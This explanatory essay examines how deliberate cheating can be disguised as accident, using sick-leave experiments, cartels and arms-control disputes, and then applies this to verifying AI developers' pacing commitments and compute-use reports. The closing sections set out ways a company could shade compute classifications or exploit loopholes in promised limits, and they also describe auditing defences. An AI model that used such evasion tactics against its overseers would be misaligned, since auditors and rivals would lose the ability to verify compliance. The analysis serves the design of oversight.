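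In the second half of that year, offices in the city of Gothenburg and the rural county of Jämtland let people born on even dates wait until the fifteenth day to produce a certificate, while those born on odd dates still had to produce one after a week. The offices publicised the rules widely, so people did not have to discover the leniency for themselves, as the callers did. Hesselius, Johansson and Larsson (2005), in *Monitoring sickness insurance claimants*, reconstructed the two groups from records of about 302,000 insured people. The average absence lasted 11.86 days under the strict rule and 12.64 under the lenient one, a rise of 6.6%. Hartman, Hesselius and Johansson (2013), in the published version of *Effects of eligibility screening in the sickness insurance*, which covers 270,000 people, put the increase at 0.6 days.

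The average hides a very uneven response. The table shows the share of absences in Gothenburg that were still going on each day.

| Day of absence | Certificate after one week | Certificate after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57.3% | 58.2% |
| 7 | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| 8 | 20.6% | 31.9% |
| 12 | 16.4% | 22.1% |
| 14 | 14.2% | 17.6% |
| 15 | 12.5% | 11.6% |
| 21 | 9.0% | 9.0% |

Short absences hardly changed. The gap between the groups opened just before the old deadline, reached 11 percentage points on day 8, and had vanished by day 15, when the lenient group also needed a certificate. Of the absences still going on day 7, 38% ended before day 8 under the strict rule and 15% under the lenient one. So roughly a quarter of the people still at home on day 7 stayed longer because the lenient rule allowed it.

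Hesselius and colleagues estimated that extending the lenient rule to everyone in Gothenburg for those six months would have cost 29 million kronor in benefits for the extra time off and saved 4.9 million in visits to the doctor.

### Malingering or convalescence

Some of those who stayed at home longer may really have been ill, but the records contain only the dates people went back to work. One of the insurance offices' arguments for the experiment was that the strict rule pushed people back too early. Under that rule, someone still unwell might return on day 8 to avoid the nuisance of getting a certificate. The lenient rule gave such people more time to recover.

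If the strict rule had sent people back to work too soon, they should have fallen ill again more often. Hesselius and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of absences, which counts against the offices' argument but doesn't settle it. The insurance system counted a new absence that began within five working days as part of the old one, so the quickest relapses would not have been recorded as new absences. People may also have recovered slowly at work without taking more time off.

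The timing of the returns is mixed evidence of exploitation. About a third of the people in the lenient group who were still absent on day 14 were back by day 15, just in time to avoid the doctor. That looks like people using up an allowance, although those who were unwell had the same reason to avoid the trip. But the gap between the groups had halved by day 12, so many of those who took extra days evidently came back before the two weeks were up. Someone who wanted as much paid leave as possible would have stayed off for the full two weeks.

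The increase of 0.6 to 0.8 days is therefore an upper estimate of exploitation. It probably isn't a passing reaction to a new rule, because the difference between the groups was much the same in Jämtland as in Gothenburg. The experiment relaxed the rule in Gothenburg, but Jämtland had let everyone wait two weeks since January 1987, and the experiment made the rule stricter for half of them.

### Oil slicks after dark

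Neither experiment changed how easily people could pass off a violation as something innocent. Nightfall makes this easier for ships that illegally discharge oily waste into the North Sea. Coast Guard aircraft can detect a slick by radar at any hour, but after sunset the crew cannot confirm by eye that it is oil, so a shipowner can contest the evidence in court. In *Temporal displacement of environmental crime* (2017), Ben Vollaard used records of Dutch surveillance flights from 1992 to 2011 to test whether ships exploited this. Illegal discharges jumped after sunset throughout the year. Daily routines on board cannot explain the jump, because the sun sets at very different times in June and December.

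In 2013 the Dutch infrastructure minister cited an estimate that ships discharged twice as much oil by night as by day. The minister was answering *Vragen van de leden Van Gerven en Kooiman* (2013), a set of questions from the Tweede Kamer about Vollaard's earlier research. Ships were very unlikely to be caught even in daylight. *Legal and Extralegal Enforcement of Pollution by Seagoing Vessels* (Van Erp, Spapens and van Wingerde, 2016) cites Vollaard's estimate that the Coast Guard detected roughly 1% of illegal discharges.

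Darkness seems to have affected when ships discharged oil, but perhaps not how much they discharged in total. A crew that would have emptied its tanks at noon may have waited until evening, in which case the jump does not reflect extra defection. *Temporal Displacement of Environmental Crime* (2015), an earlier version of the paper, found the shift to night only after 1999, when rules had tightened and ships were discharging much less oil overall. On that account, crews began to hide their discharges when enforcement became a more serious threat, and the amount of oil involved was fairly small.

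### A few heavy cheats or many light ones

In the call-centre data, a minority of callers did most of the cheating, much as only some dictators in the laboratory took more when they had an excuse. The flight records cannot show whether a few ships were similarly responsible for most of the oil.

In Sweden, by contrast, the response was concentrated in absences that had already lasted about a week, and no obvious type of person accounted for it. Men responded more strongly than women, but age and income made almost no difference. The published figures describe absences rather than people, so they don't show whether the same individuals repeatedly extended their leave.

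This matters because a lenient rule copes much better with a few heavy cheats than with many light ones. Suppose two groups of 100 people each play 27 rounds with a partner, and accidents flip one action in eight. In the first group, everyone intends to defect 5% of the time. In the second, ten people intend to defect half the time and the other 90 never do. Both groups produce the same number of defections, about 16% of all actions. The rule from the theory section, applied to both groups, would ignore single defections but accuse anyone with seven or more in 27 rounds.

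- With ten heavy cheats, the rule accuses practically all ten, along with about four honest people. Expelling those 14 would end nearly all the deliberate defection.
- With 100 light cheats, the rule also accuses about 14 people. Expelling them would remove only about a seventh of the deliberate defection, because the other 86 behave in the same way and were luckier.

If a few people do most of the cheating, a partner can forgive isolated lapses and keep a record of who repeats them. The Swedish offices already did something similar, since they could require people who had claimed too often to provide a certificate from the first day. When everyone cheats a little, nobody's record stands out, and the partner must either accept the loss or tighten the rule for everyone, including honest claimants.

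The fundraising company could also spread its losses over hundreds of callers, most of whom did not respond to the change. Someone with a single partner, such as a state that has signed a treaty with one rival, cannot do this. If 30% of possible partners would exploit leniency, that state faces a 30% chance of losing everything a cheat could take, unless it notices in time and stops being lenient.

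## Historical cases: cartels and arms treaties

Firms in a cartel and states in an arms treaty resemble competing AI developers more than laboratory players or employees do. They are rivals, each could gain a great deal by cheating, and usually no court will enforce their agreement. But no experimenter controlled the noise in these cases, and people still disagree about who cheated in some of them.

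### Sugar refiners who investigated before retaliating

In 1927, companies that refined nearly all the cane sugar in the United States formed a trade association called the Sugar Institute. It lasted until 1936, when the Supreme Court ruled against its practices. Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*, studied detailed notes of its weekly meetings. The refiners agreed to do business in the same way, so that a secret discount to a favoured customer would be easier to spot. Prices rose as a result, even though the refiners did not fix prices or output.

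Uniform terms reduce noise. If every refiner has its own arrangements for freight and credit, an odd-looking invoice may well be innocent. Suppose four in five firms are honest, and an honest firm looks guilty one time in eight. As calculated earlier, a firm that looks guilty once then has a 36% chance of being honest. If uniform terms reduce the error rate to one in fifty, that chance falls to about 8%.

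The meetings also let a refiner explain an unusual move so that rivals would not mistake it for cheating. When refiners suspected a rival of discounting, they discussed the evidence and heard its explanation before deciding whether it had cheated. Some firms did cheat, but the others retaliated only to a limited extent, partly because of the refiners' contracts with their selling agents.

This is almost the reverse of Green and Porter's model, in which nobody cheats but everyone joins in the punishment. The sugar refiners could be more lenient because, unlike the firms in that model, they could investigate and distinguish some accidents from cheating.

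Talking is not enough on its own, as the many false claims of accident in the Nottingham experiment showed. Firms can also send each other false reports. In the 1990s, members of a cartel in lysine, an animal feed additive, monitored one another through sales reports, and an internal memo proposed hiding 1,000 tons of sales. The cartel was still largely successful, so an agreement can survive some cheating.

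### A railway cartel and its price wars

The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of railways that carried freight from Chicago to the Atlantic coast in the 1880s. It operated openly, because the United States had not yet outlawed such agreements. A railway that lost traffic could not be sure whether demand had shifted by chance or a rival had secretly offered shippers a discount. The agreement sometimes broke down into price wars.

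These price wars punished cheats if the railways were giving secret discounts, but Green and Porter's theory implies that they punished only bad luck. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, compared their theory with one by Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner, in which firms are most tempted to undercut each other when demand is high. He estimated several models of what caused the wars and looked for signs of secret price cuts. His estimates gave some support to Green and Porter.

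That support does not show that every railway was honest. Green and Porter's model predicts that suspicious fluctuations set off price wars, but a real discount can also cause such a fluctuation.

Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, accounted for factors that earlier work had left out, including commodity shocks and the rates charged by other forms of transport. They found that unexpected commodity shocks, not ordinary cycles in demand, triggered the cartel's unstable periods. This fits the bad-luck explanation, since no railway controlled the price of corn. But a sudden shock would also have been a good time for a secret discount, because rivals could blame the market for their lost traffic.

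### The anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. According to Frontline's *The 1979 Anthrax Leak in Sverdlovsk*, it affected 94 people and killed at least 64 of them over six weeks. The spores came from Compound 19, a military site where staff had failed to replace a vent filter. A former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme later said the site produced anthrax on an industrial scale. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such production but allowed defensive research.

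Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, use declassified American documents to trace the dispute that followed. In October 1979, a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident in Russia. More detailed reports appeared early in 1980, and American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and signs that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city.

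Soviet officials replied that people had eaten contaminated meat. In March 1980 the state news agency Tass described the outbreak as natural and accused Washington of using it to speed up the arms race. American analysts rejected this explanation, but the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) also asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to examine the evidence. Meselson doubted the American account and came to find the Soviet one believable, for several reasons:

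- Anthrax occurred naturally in the area, and vets had reported deaths among animals before doctors reported any among people.
- The American case relied mostly on second-hand accounts from Soviet doctors. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual.
- The deaths continued for weeks, while scientists generally thought that inhaled anthrax made people ill within days.
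- The same intelligence agencies had made another accusation about biological weapons, known as "yellow rain", that did not stand up.

Soviet scientists presented autopsy data at meetings in the United States in April 1988. They said so many victims were men because the head of the household got the largest portion of meat. Meselson called the meat explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with current knowledge, and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it. He also wanted a thorough investigation, but Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners.

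In February 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, contradicted the official story. He told President George H. W. Bush that an accident at a biological weapons site had caused the outbreak. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in the region in 1979, and he later said that the KGB had admitted the military's responsibility to him.

Meselson then led a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. Autopsy slides showed the damage typical of inhaled anthrax. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military site. Livestock had died farther along the same line, which matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak. The team also rediscovered research from the 1950s showing that inhaled anthrax can take weeks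 to cause symptoms.

Even then, the evidence did not show whether the site had been making weapons. Meselson estimated that the site had released no more than a gram, which could have come from permitted defensive research, while American military experts thought it must have been pounds. In 1998, a Russian general was still denying that the site had caused the outbreak.

The leak was an accident, but it exposed a deliberate breach, the weapons programme behind it. Officials then blamed a different accident, contaminated meat. Like the Wisconsin dictators who gave exactly $1, they chose something that chance might have produced.

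It is less clear what the Soviet Union gained from the excuse. It persuaded some influential scientists for more than a decade, but American intelligence rejected it almost from the start. The Soviet Union moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where a new plant had an estimated capacity of 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. American suspicions did not stop this, so it might have gone ahead even if those scientists had rejected the excuse sooner.

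### A radar too large to hide

The Soviet Union had a much weaker excuse for a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed radars for early warning of a missile attack only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, which made them harder to use for guiding a nationwide missile defence. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) describes the Krasnoyarsk radar as more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory. One of its buildings was about 80 metres tall.

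An American satellite found the radar in July 1983. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, a purpose the treaty did not restrict. American negotiators had once asked for a right to approve large radars built for such purposes, and then for advance notice of them, but the Soviet side had refused both. This left either side able to build a prohibited radar and claim it had a permitted purpose. But the radar's design and position were poorly suited to tracking objects in space, and even critics of the Reagan administration found the explanation unconvincing.

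Soviet officials knew that their explanation of the radar was false. Vitaly Katayev, a Soviet arms control specialist, acknowledged in an internal note in December 1986 that the radar violated the treaty. In July 1988, another official still told reporters that it would track "space objects", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze called it an "open violation" in a speech to the Soviet parliament, according to the newspaper's October 1989 article *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

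The American government was right about the violation but may have been wrong about its purpose. It suggested in its reports that the radar could be part of preparations for a nationwide missile defence. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2019), Shevardnadze privately told the American secretary of state that the radar was for early warning and that the Soviet Union had chosen the site for convenience and to save money. A breach can therefore be deliberate without being part of a larger plan to gain an advantage.

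The United States kept up its demands for six years, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar. Koch and colleagues credit American persistence and the change of leadership under Mikhail Gorbachev. The physical evidence must have helped too, since nobody could move or disguise a building that size. Proposals to check AI developers' computing power also depend on equipment that is hard to hide.

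### What happens after detection

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that detecting a violation does little by itself. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), he examined whether a government that expects to be caught might cheat anyway because it expects the consequences to be mild. He developed the argument in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts (2001) revisits in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*

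Iklé thought that a violator could hope to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the response. The injured country might not want to jeopardise other plans it had with the violator. People around the world would soon forget the violation. And if the injured country only restored the military balance, the violator would be no worse off than if it had never cheated. Iklé argued that to deter cheating, the response must do more than restore the balance, so the injured country must accept higher military spending and a greater risk of an arms race.

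Doubt makes each of these problems worse. Evidence has to convince the public as well as intelligence analysts, and a government that would prefer not to act can say it is waiting for proof. Roberts notes that allies must find it more convenient to argue about American evidence than to join in punishing the violator.

How others respond to cheating matters a great deal. Suppose cheating is worth 10 points to a violator who gets away with it, and inspectors detect 90% of violations. If others respond to a detected violation, the violator loses those 10 points and incurs a penalty.

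- If others respond to every violation that inspectors detect, a penalty of just over 1 point is enough to make cheating unprofitable.
- If they respond to only three in ten, the penalty has to be about 27 points.
- If they still respond to only three in ten but inspectors detect every violation, the penalty has to be about 23 points.

Better detection therefore does little to deter cheating when other countries rarely act on it.

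Germany took advantage of this reluctance after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles limited its armed forces, and its governments evaded the limits while playing down each breach. Koch and colleagues report that this persuaded the British but not the French. Britain was lenient partly because it wanted to support Germany's fragile democratic government. When the Allies insisted, Germany met some of their demands, which eased the pressure, but it kept evading the limits.

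Governments may also keep quiet about violations they are sure of. Declassified documents on nuclear weapons show that American leaders obscured some violations when they thought that a country's progress could not be reversed and that publicity would lead others to break the rules too.

### Yellow rain

In 1981, while it was arguing with the Soviet Union about Sverdlovsk, the United States also alleged that communist forces in South-East Asia were using poisons made by fungi, which became known as yellow rain. A CIA assessment in February 1982 concluded that the Soviet Union had developed the toxins and supplied them to forces in Laos and Vietnam, and that thousands of people had died since at least 1976. It called this the best explanation for all the evidence.

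Meselson and other scientists later examined the yellow spots and found they were largely pollen, in droppings from wild bees. Wampler and Blanton describe the accusation as unsubstantiated, and The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* calls it widely discredited. Some researchers still defend the accusation, partly because bee droppings do not explain every report of illness, but the evidence was too weak for such a serious charge.

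The American government had reasons to believe the accusation. Refugees described attacks, and analysts correctly believed that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme. But the analysts were probably wrong about the attacks. A rival's known cheating makes a new accusation more likely to be true, but it also makes people less careful about checking it.

Roberts reports that the mistake led many American allies to conclude that the United States could not be trusted to keep its evidence straight. Meselson's doubts about Sverdlovsk probably grew for the same reason. The false alarm thus made it easier for the Soviet Union to deny the real violation at Sverdlovsk.

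### The weapons that Iraq no longer had

The false alarm over Iraq did far more harm. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and to let inspectors verify that it had done so. Iraq obstructed the inspectors and concealed a biological weapons programme until 1995. In 2001 Roberts described noncompliance as an objective fact and called Iraq's weapons programmes "a real and substantial military threat".

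In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched for banned weapons and found no stockpiles, only some old chemical munitions. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had done much of this secretly and without keeping full records, so it could not later prove what it had done. Saddam Hussein also wanted Iran to believe that Iraq might still have such weapons.

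Koch and colleagues refer to Iraq's "real and apparent violations". Iraq did violate its obligation to be open with the inspectors. Many governments took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons, which was reasonable given its record but wrong.

Clean inspections did little to change their minds, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that a country is hiding weapons, and three independent inspections find nothing. If each inspection had a 50% chance of finding any hidden weapons, the observer should now be about 53% sure. If the observer thinks the country hides weapons so well that each inspection had only a 10% chance of finding them, the observer should still be about 87% sure.

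An honest country with a bad record may be unable to clear its name, because observers can attribute every clean inspection to skilful concealment. The same reasoning would have been correct about the Soviet Union, which was hiding a weapons programme. A rule strict enough to justify acting on suspicion against the Soviet Union would also have justified acting against the honest country.

Neither overlooking a real violation nor punishing an imagined one is always the safer mistake. Patience over Sverdlovsk left a huge weapons programme in place, though a harsher response might not have ended it. Acting on suspicion in Iraq led to a war over stockpiles that did not exist. In a laboratory game, by contrast, players lose only a few points to a false alarm and can return to cooperation in the next round.

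### The cases that nobody can study

These cases are poor evidence of how often people hide cheating behind noise, because a perfectly concealed violation leaves no case to study. If the staff at Compound 19 had replaced the filter, nobody would have fallen ill, and the programme might have stayed hidden for longer. Odd events that turn out to be harmless also rarely become famous, because people soon lose interest in them.

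Suppose 100 ambiguous events occur under various treaties, of which 80 are innocent and 20 are deliberate violations. Seven of the violations become famous, and so do three of the innocent events because governments react to them so badly. A historian who studied the ten famous cases would find that 70% were deliberate, although only 20% of all the events were. The opposite bias is possible if most violations stay hidden and false alarms attract more attention.

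Koch and colleagues chose four cases in which the violations were not in dispute, and report that deterrence failed in all of them. That result was almost inevitable because they did not include any agreement that a party had been tempted to break but kept. They acknowledge that critics might call the sample skewed, and reply that agreements with no violations have been rare in the past century. But an agreement that the parties keep for decades and break once still counts as violated, so the rarity of agreements without violations does not show how often deterrence fails. The sample also weakens their finding that authoritarian governments are more likely to cheat, because it has no comparison group of governments that complied.

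The cartel evidence is better in this respect because researchers can compare suspicious periods with ordinary ones. The railway data cover quiet periods as well as price wars, and the sugar refiners' notes record discussions of moves that might only have looked like cheating. Neither source includes discounts that nobody suspected, and two cartels cannot represent all the others.

A similar record for treaties would need to include every question that one party raised about another's conduct, including those with innocent answers. In March 1992, for example, the American government raised the possibility that some permitted radars were violating the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by passing tracking data to Moscow's missile defences. In January 1993 it decided that this was not a violation. Koch and colleagues mention this episode in a footnote, though they devote a whole chapter to the Krasnoyarsk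 radar.

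## AI developers: what a promise to slow down leaves ambiguous

In September 2026 the leaders of the largest American AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development. If they turn that into an agreement, each company will have to judge whether its rivals are keeping to it, as the sugar refiners and the parties to arms treaties did.

A conditional pause is a promise to slow or stop AI development if rivals do the same. None was in force by early December 2026, so there is no record yet of a company breaking one and blaming an accident. But companies have made narrower promises, and researchers have worked out in some detail how a company could report what its computers are doing. Both suggest where a deliberate breach could look innocent.

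### What the companies have promised

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments try to coordinate with China. He said that pacing did not mean halting.

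Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all publicly agreed. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that they still had to settle what "slow" meant. Two months later, Leicht (2026) argued in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what it meant.

Anthropic and OpenAI both published more detailed proposals on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still called a pause "both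 infeasible and undesirable".

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), by Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or how to pass the check. OpenAI also says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety.

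The delay a waiting period is expected to cause roughly indicates what a company could gain by secretly ignoring it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, projected that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively, and the pretraining delay would do so by only two or three days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

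By these figures, a company that ignored a 60-day wait while its rivals kept to it might gain a lead of a few months. Both estimates rely on modelling by the AI Futures Project, a research group, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

### Terms that leave room for argument

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) quotes Anthropic's commitment and calls it inadequate. Anthropic promises not to use a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" for research "aimed at" making future models more capable for 14 days after training the model.

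If several companies made this promise, they could disagree about most of its terms. Developers train a model in stages and can use an early version before the last stage ends, so they could start counting the 14 days on different dates. They also have to decide whether a new model advances the frontier or only matches it.

The words "aimed at" make the rule depend on purpose, which outsiders cannot observe. Suppose engineers use the new model to find out why an older one deceives its users, and their method also makes later models better at ordinary work. Judged by their purpose, they have kept the promise. But they have broken it under the definition Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which covers any use of computing power that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety.

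A delay is also ambiguous because outsiders don't know what the company would have done otherwise. A developer whose chips arrive late could describe the wait as caution, much as errors in the Harvard experiment sometimes turned an intended defection into cooperation. This possibility doesn't show that the delays at Anthropic or OpenAI were involuntary, but a rival deciding whether to match them would want to rule it out.

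A company's reason for leaving an agreement could also be legitimate or a pretext. Amodei wrote that American companies can safely slow down only by as much as they lead their Chinese competitors. A company could therefore withdraw and say that a Chinese developer was catching up, and its partners would have to judge an estimate of that developer's secret work.

A dispute over wording has already arisen under California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at cybersecurity, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required extra safeguards to stop the model from acting against its developers' intentions.

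OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in indirect tests. It also said it was confident that it had complied with the law. The two sides disputed only what OpenAI had promised, so better monitoring of its actions would not have settled the matter.

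### What the computers are doing

Rivals could avoid some arguments about purpose by measuring computing power instead. Dean and Larsen propose that each company log every job its computers run, sort the jobs into categories, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. The table shows their two example reports, one without a slowdown and one with.

| Use of computing power | No slowdown | Slowdown |
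|---|---|---|
| Improving capabilities | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every proposal short of switching off the chips, including waiting periods, needs verified records of how compute is used, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on computers that nobody monitors. A complete stop would be easier to check, since an idle data centre has no permitted work that could hide forbidden work. Technical tools for checking busy data centres are not ready, as the blogger David wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026). Under a slowdown, the machines keep running and compliance depends on what they are used for, much as the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk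 radar was about the radar's purpose.

Safety research is hard to separate from capability research because the same result can serve both. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works if companies reframe their projects to avoid the label. Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would be simplest, but the authors prefer to exempt some activities, partly so that companies can spend the computing power they free up on safety. They would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI, and they do not expect any definition to match an activity's real effects.

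Serving customers can overlap with training too. A company may train new models on its customers' conversations, so Dean and Larsen count that share of customer use as capability work. Lifland points out that someone could also use a customer account to do AI research whose results get back to the company. Auditors can't always check by reading the conversations, because companies promise some customers not to keep them.

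An honest mistake in classifying computing jobs looks the same as a deliberate one, and a slowdown makes such mistakes matter more. Suppose 5% of the computing power that a company reports as serving customers, checking for misuse or other research really improves capabilities. Without a slowdown, those categories make up 27% of the total, so the mistake hides 1.35 percentage points, equal to 2% of the reported capability work. With the slowdown, they make up 73%, so it hides 3.65 points, equal to 18% of the reported capability work. The effect grows because the same error rate applies to more permitted work, while there is less reported capability work to compare it with.

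Governments already face this problem when they use computing power to decide which models to regulate. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities in the accounting create loopholes. They propose seven principles, partly to leave less room for gaming without discouraging companies from reducing risks.

### How much research fits inside a 6% error

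Dean and Larsen think that their basic method would not withstand determined evasion, but argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. How much extra research that allows depends on what the 6% is a share of. In Larsen and Dean's blog version of the proposal (2026), they discuss a cap of 15% of computing power on capability research. Suppose a company reports exactly 15%:

- If the error is 6% of the reported research, the true figure could be 15.9%. That is hardly worth cheating for.
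- If the error is 6% of all the company's computing power, the true figure could be 21%. The company could then do 40% more research than a rival that kept to the cap.

Even in the second case, the cap would achieve most of its purpose, because a company that cut capability research from 66% to 21% would have made 88% of the promised reduction. But its rivals would care about their position relative to that company, and they might find a 40% advantage intolerable.

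Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration in which AI improves AI, by about a year. If the delay were proportional to the cut in research, a company that used the hidden 6 points would gain about six weeks. The gain would probably be larger, because extra computing power usually helps most when researchers have little of it.

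Auditors might also be as likely to overstate a company's research as to understate it, in which case their mistakes would tend to cancel out over many reports. But a company that resolved every doubtful case in its own favour would stay near the same edge of the margin of error each time.

### Errors that nobody has to plan

Dean and Larsen warn that a company's reports could become misleading "without explicit deception", especially when the company relies on computing power that its reports don't cover or misclassifies capability work. People who must keep a number below a limit tend to find reasons why doubtful items don't count.

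Suppose a research team leaves out the 5% of its work that it considers borderline. The staff who compile the figures then exclude 5% of what remains, and a senior reviewer does the same. Each could defend their decision, but the final figure is 14% too low, so a reported 15% would really be 17.5%. Nobody involved has to know the total error. Haisley and Weber's dictators likewise interpreted unclear odds in the way that suited them.

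Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state explicitly that they are not doing the kinds of work most open to this drift. They also want the reports to go through a channel that carries penalties for false statements, starting with the safety frameworks required by SB 53 and moving to one with real liability, such as financial disclosures. Executives who might have to answer for an error would have a reason to look for it, whereas participants in the hidden-payoff games could decline to look without penalty.

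The reports would also describe a random sample of projects that the company had not counted as capability work, perhaps 30 at a time. Suppose an honest company misclassifies 5% of such projects and a dishonest one 10%. On average, a report would contain 1.5 misclassified projects if the company were honest and 3 if it were dishonest, too small a difference to justify an accusation. Rivals would need about 150 projects, or ten weeks of reports, to catch 80% of dishonest companies while accusing no more than 5% of honest ones.

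This calculation, like Rubinstein's rule for judging a long record, requires a known accident rate. The players at Harvard knew that the computer would switch one move in eight, but nobody has yet measured how often an honest AI company misclassifies its work. If the honest rate could be as high as 10%, no number of reports would show that the company in this example was cheating. A company can also change its error rate by putting more or less effort into its records. Trustees in Regner and Matthey's experiment had a similar choice when they could pick an unreliable way to return money.

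### Yardsticks for capability

A limit on capabilities would not depend on what researchers were trying to do, but companies would need to agree on how to measure them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity as a shared measure, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

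perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words in the test (strictly, word fragments), and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower scores mean better prediction. OpenAI would use the measure alongside other tests.

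Perplexity could leave out much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning, for example, rewards a model for completing tasks, which can make it more capable without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stay within a limit on perplexity and still build much more capable models.

Rivals could not easily tell whether a company was deliberately avoiding the limit. A company that put more effort into reinforcement learning might be trying to get around the limit, or it might have done the same without one because the method worked. Its perplexity score would be the same in both cases.

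Companies also have legitimate reasons to keep some evidence from rivals. The details that would best prove a company was keeping its promise may help competitors catch up, so refusing to publish them is weak evidence of cheating.

### Who could tell an accident from a choice

An evaluator inside the company could see the evidence without passing it to rivals. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any slowdown, and Altman said OpenAI would have them too. Evaluators might also learn what researchers were trying to do. In the follow-up to the Harvard experiment, players cooperated more when they could see their partners' intentions.

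Outside assessment cannot yet do this. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the best current assessments of AI companies lack features that are standard in older industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on private information. The paper sets out four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited time to continuous checking designed to withstand deception.

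Rivals also have to trust the evaluator. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported that Anthropic had suggested METR, which evaluates AI models, but that sceptics thought METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic disqualified it. When an evaluator has such ties, a company it accuses could challenge the evaluator's impartiality instead of the finding, and others might still suspect a company it clears.

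Evaluators also can't make a company change course. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that companies must also be required to fix the problems testers find, and that someone must be clearly responsible for each step. Iklé had made much the same point about arms treaties.

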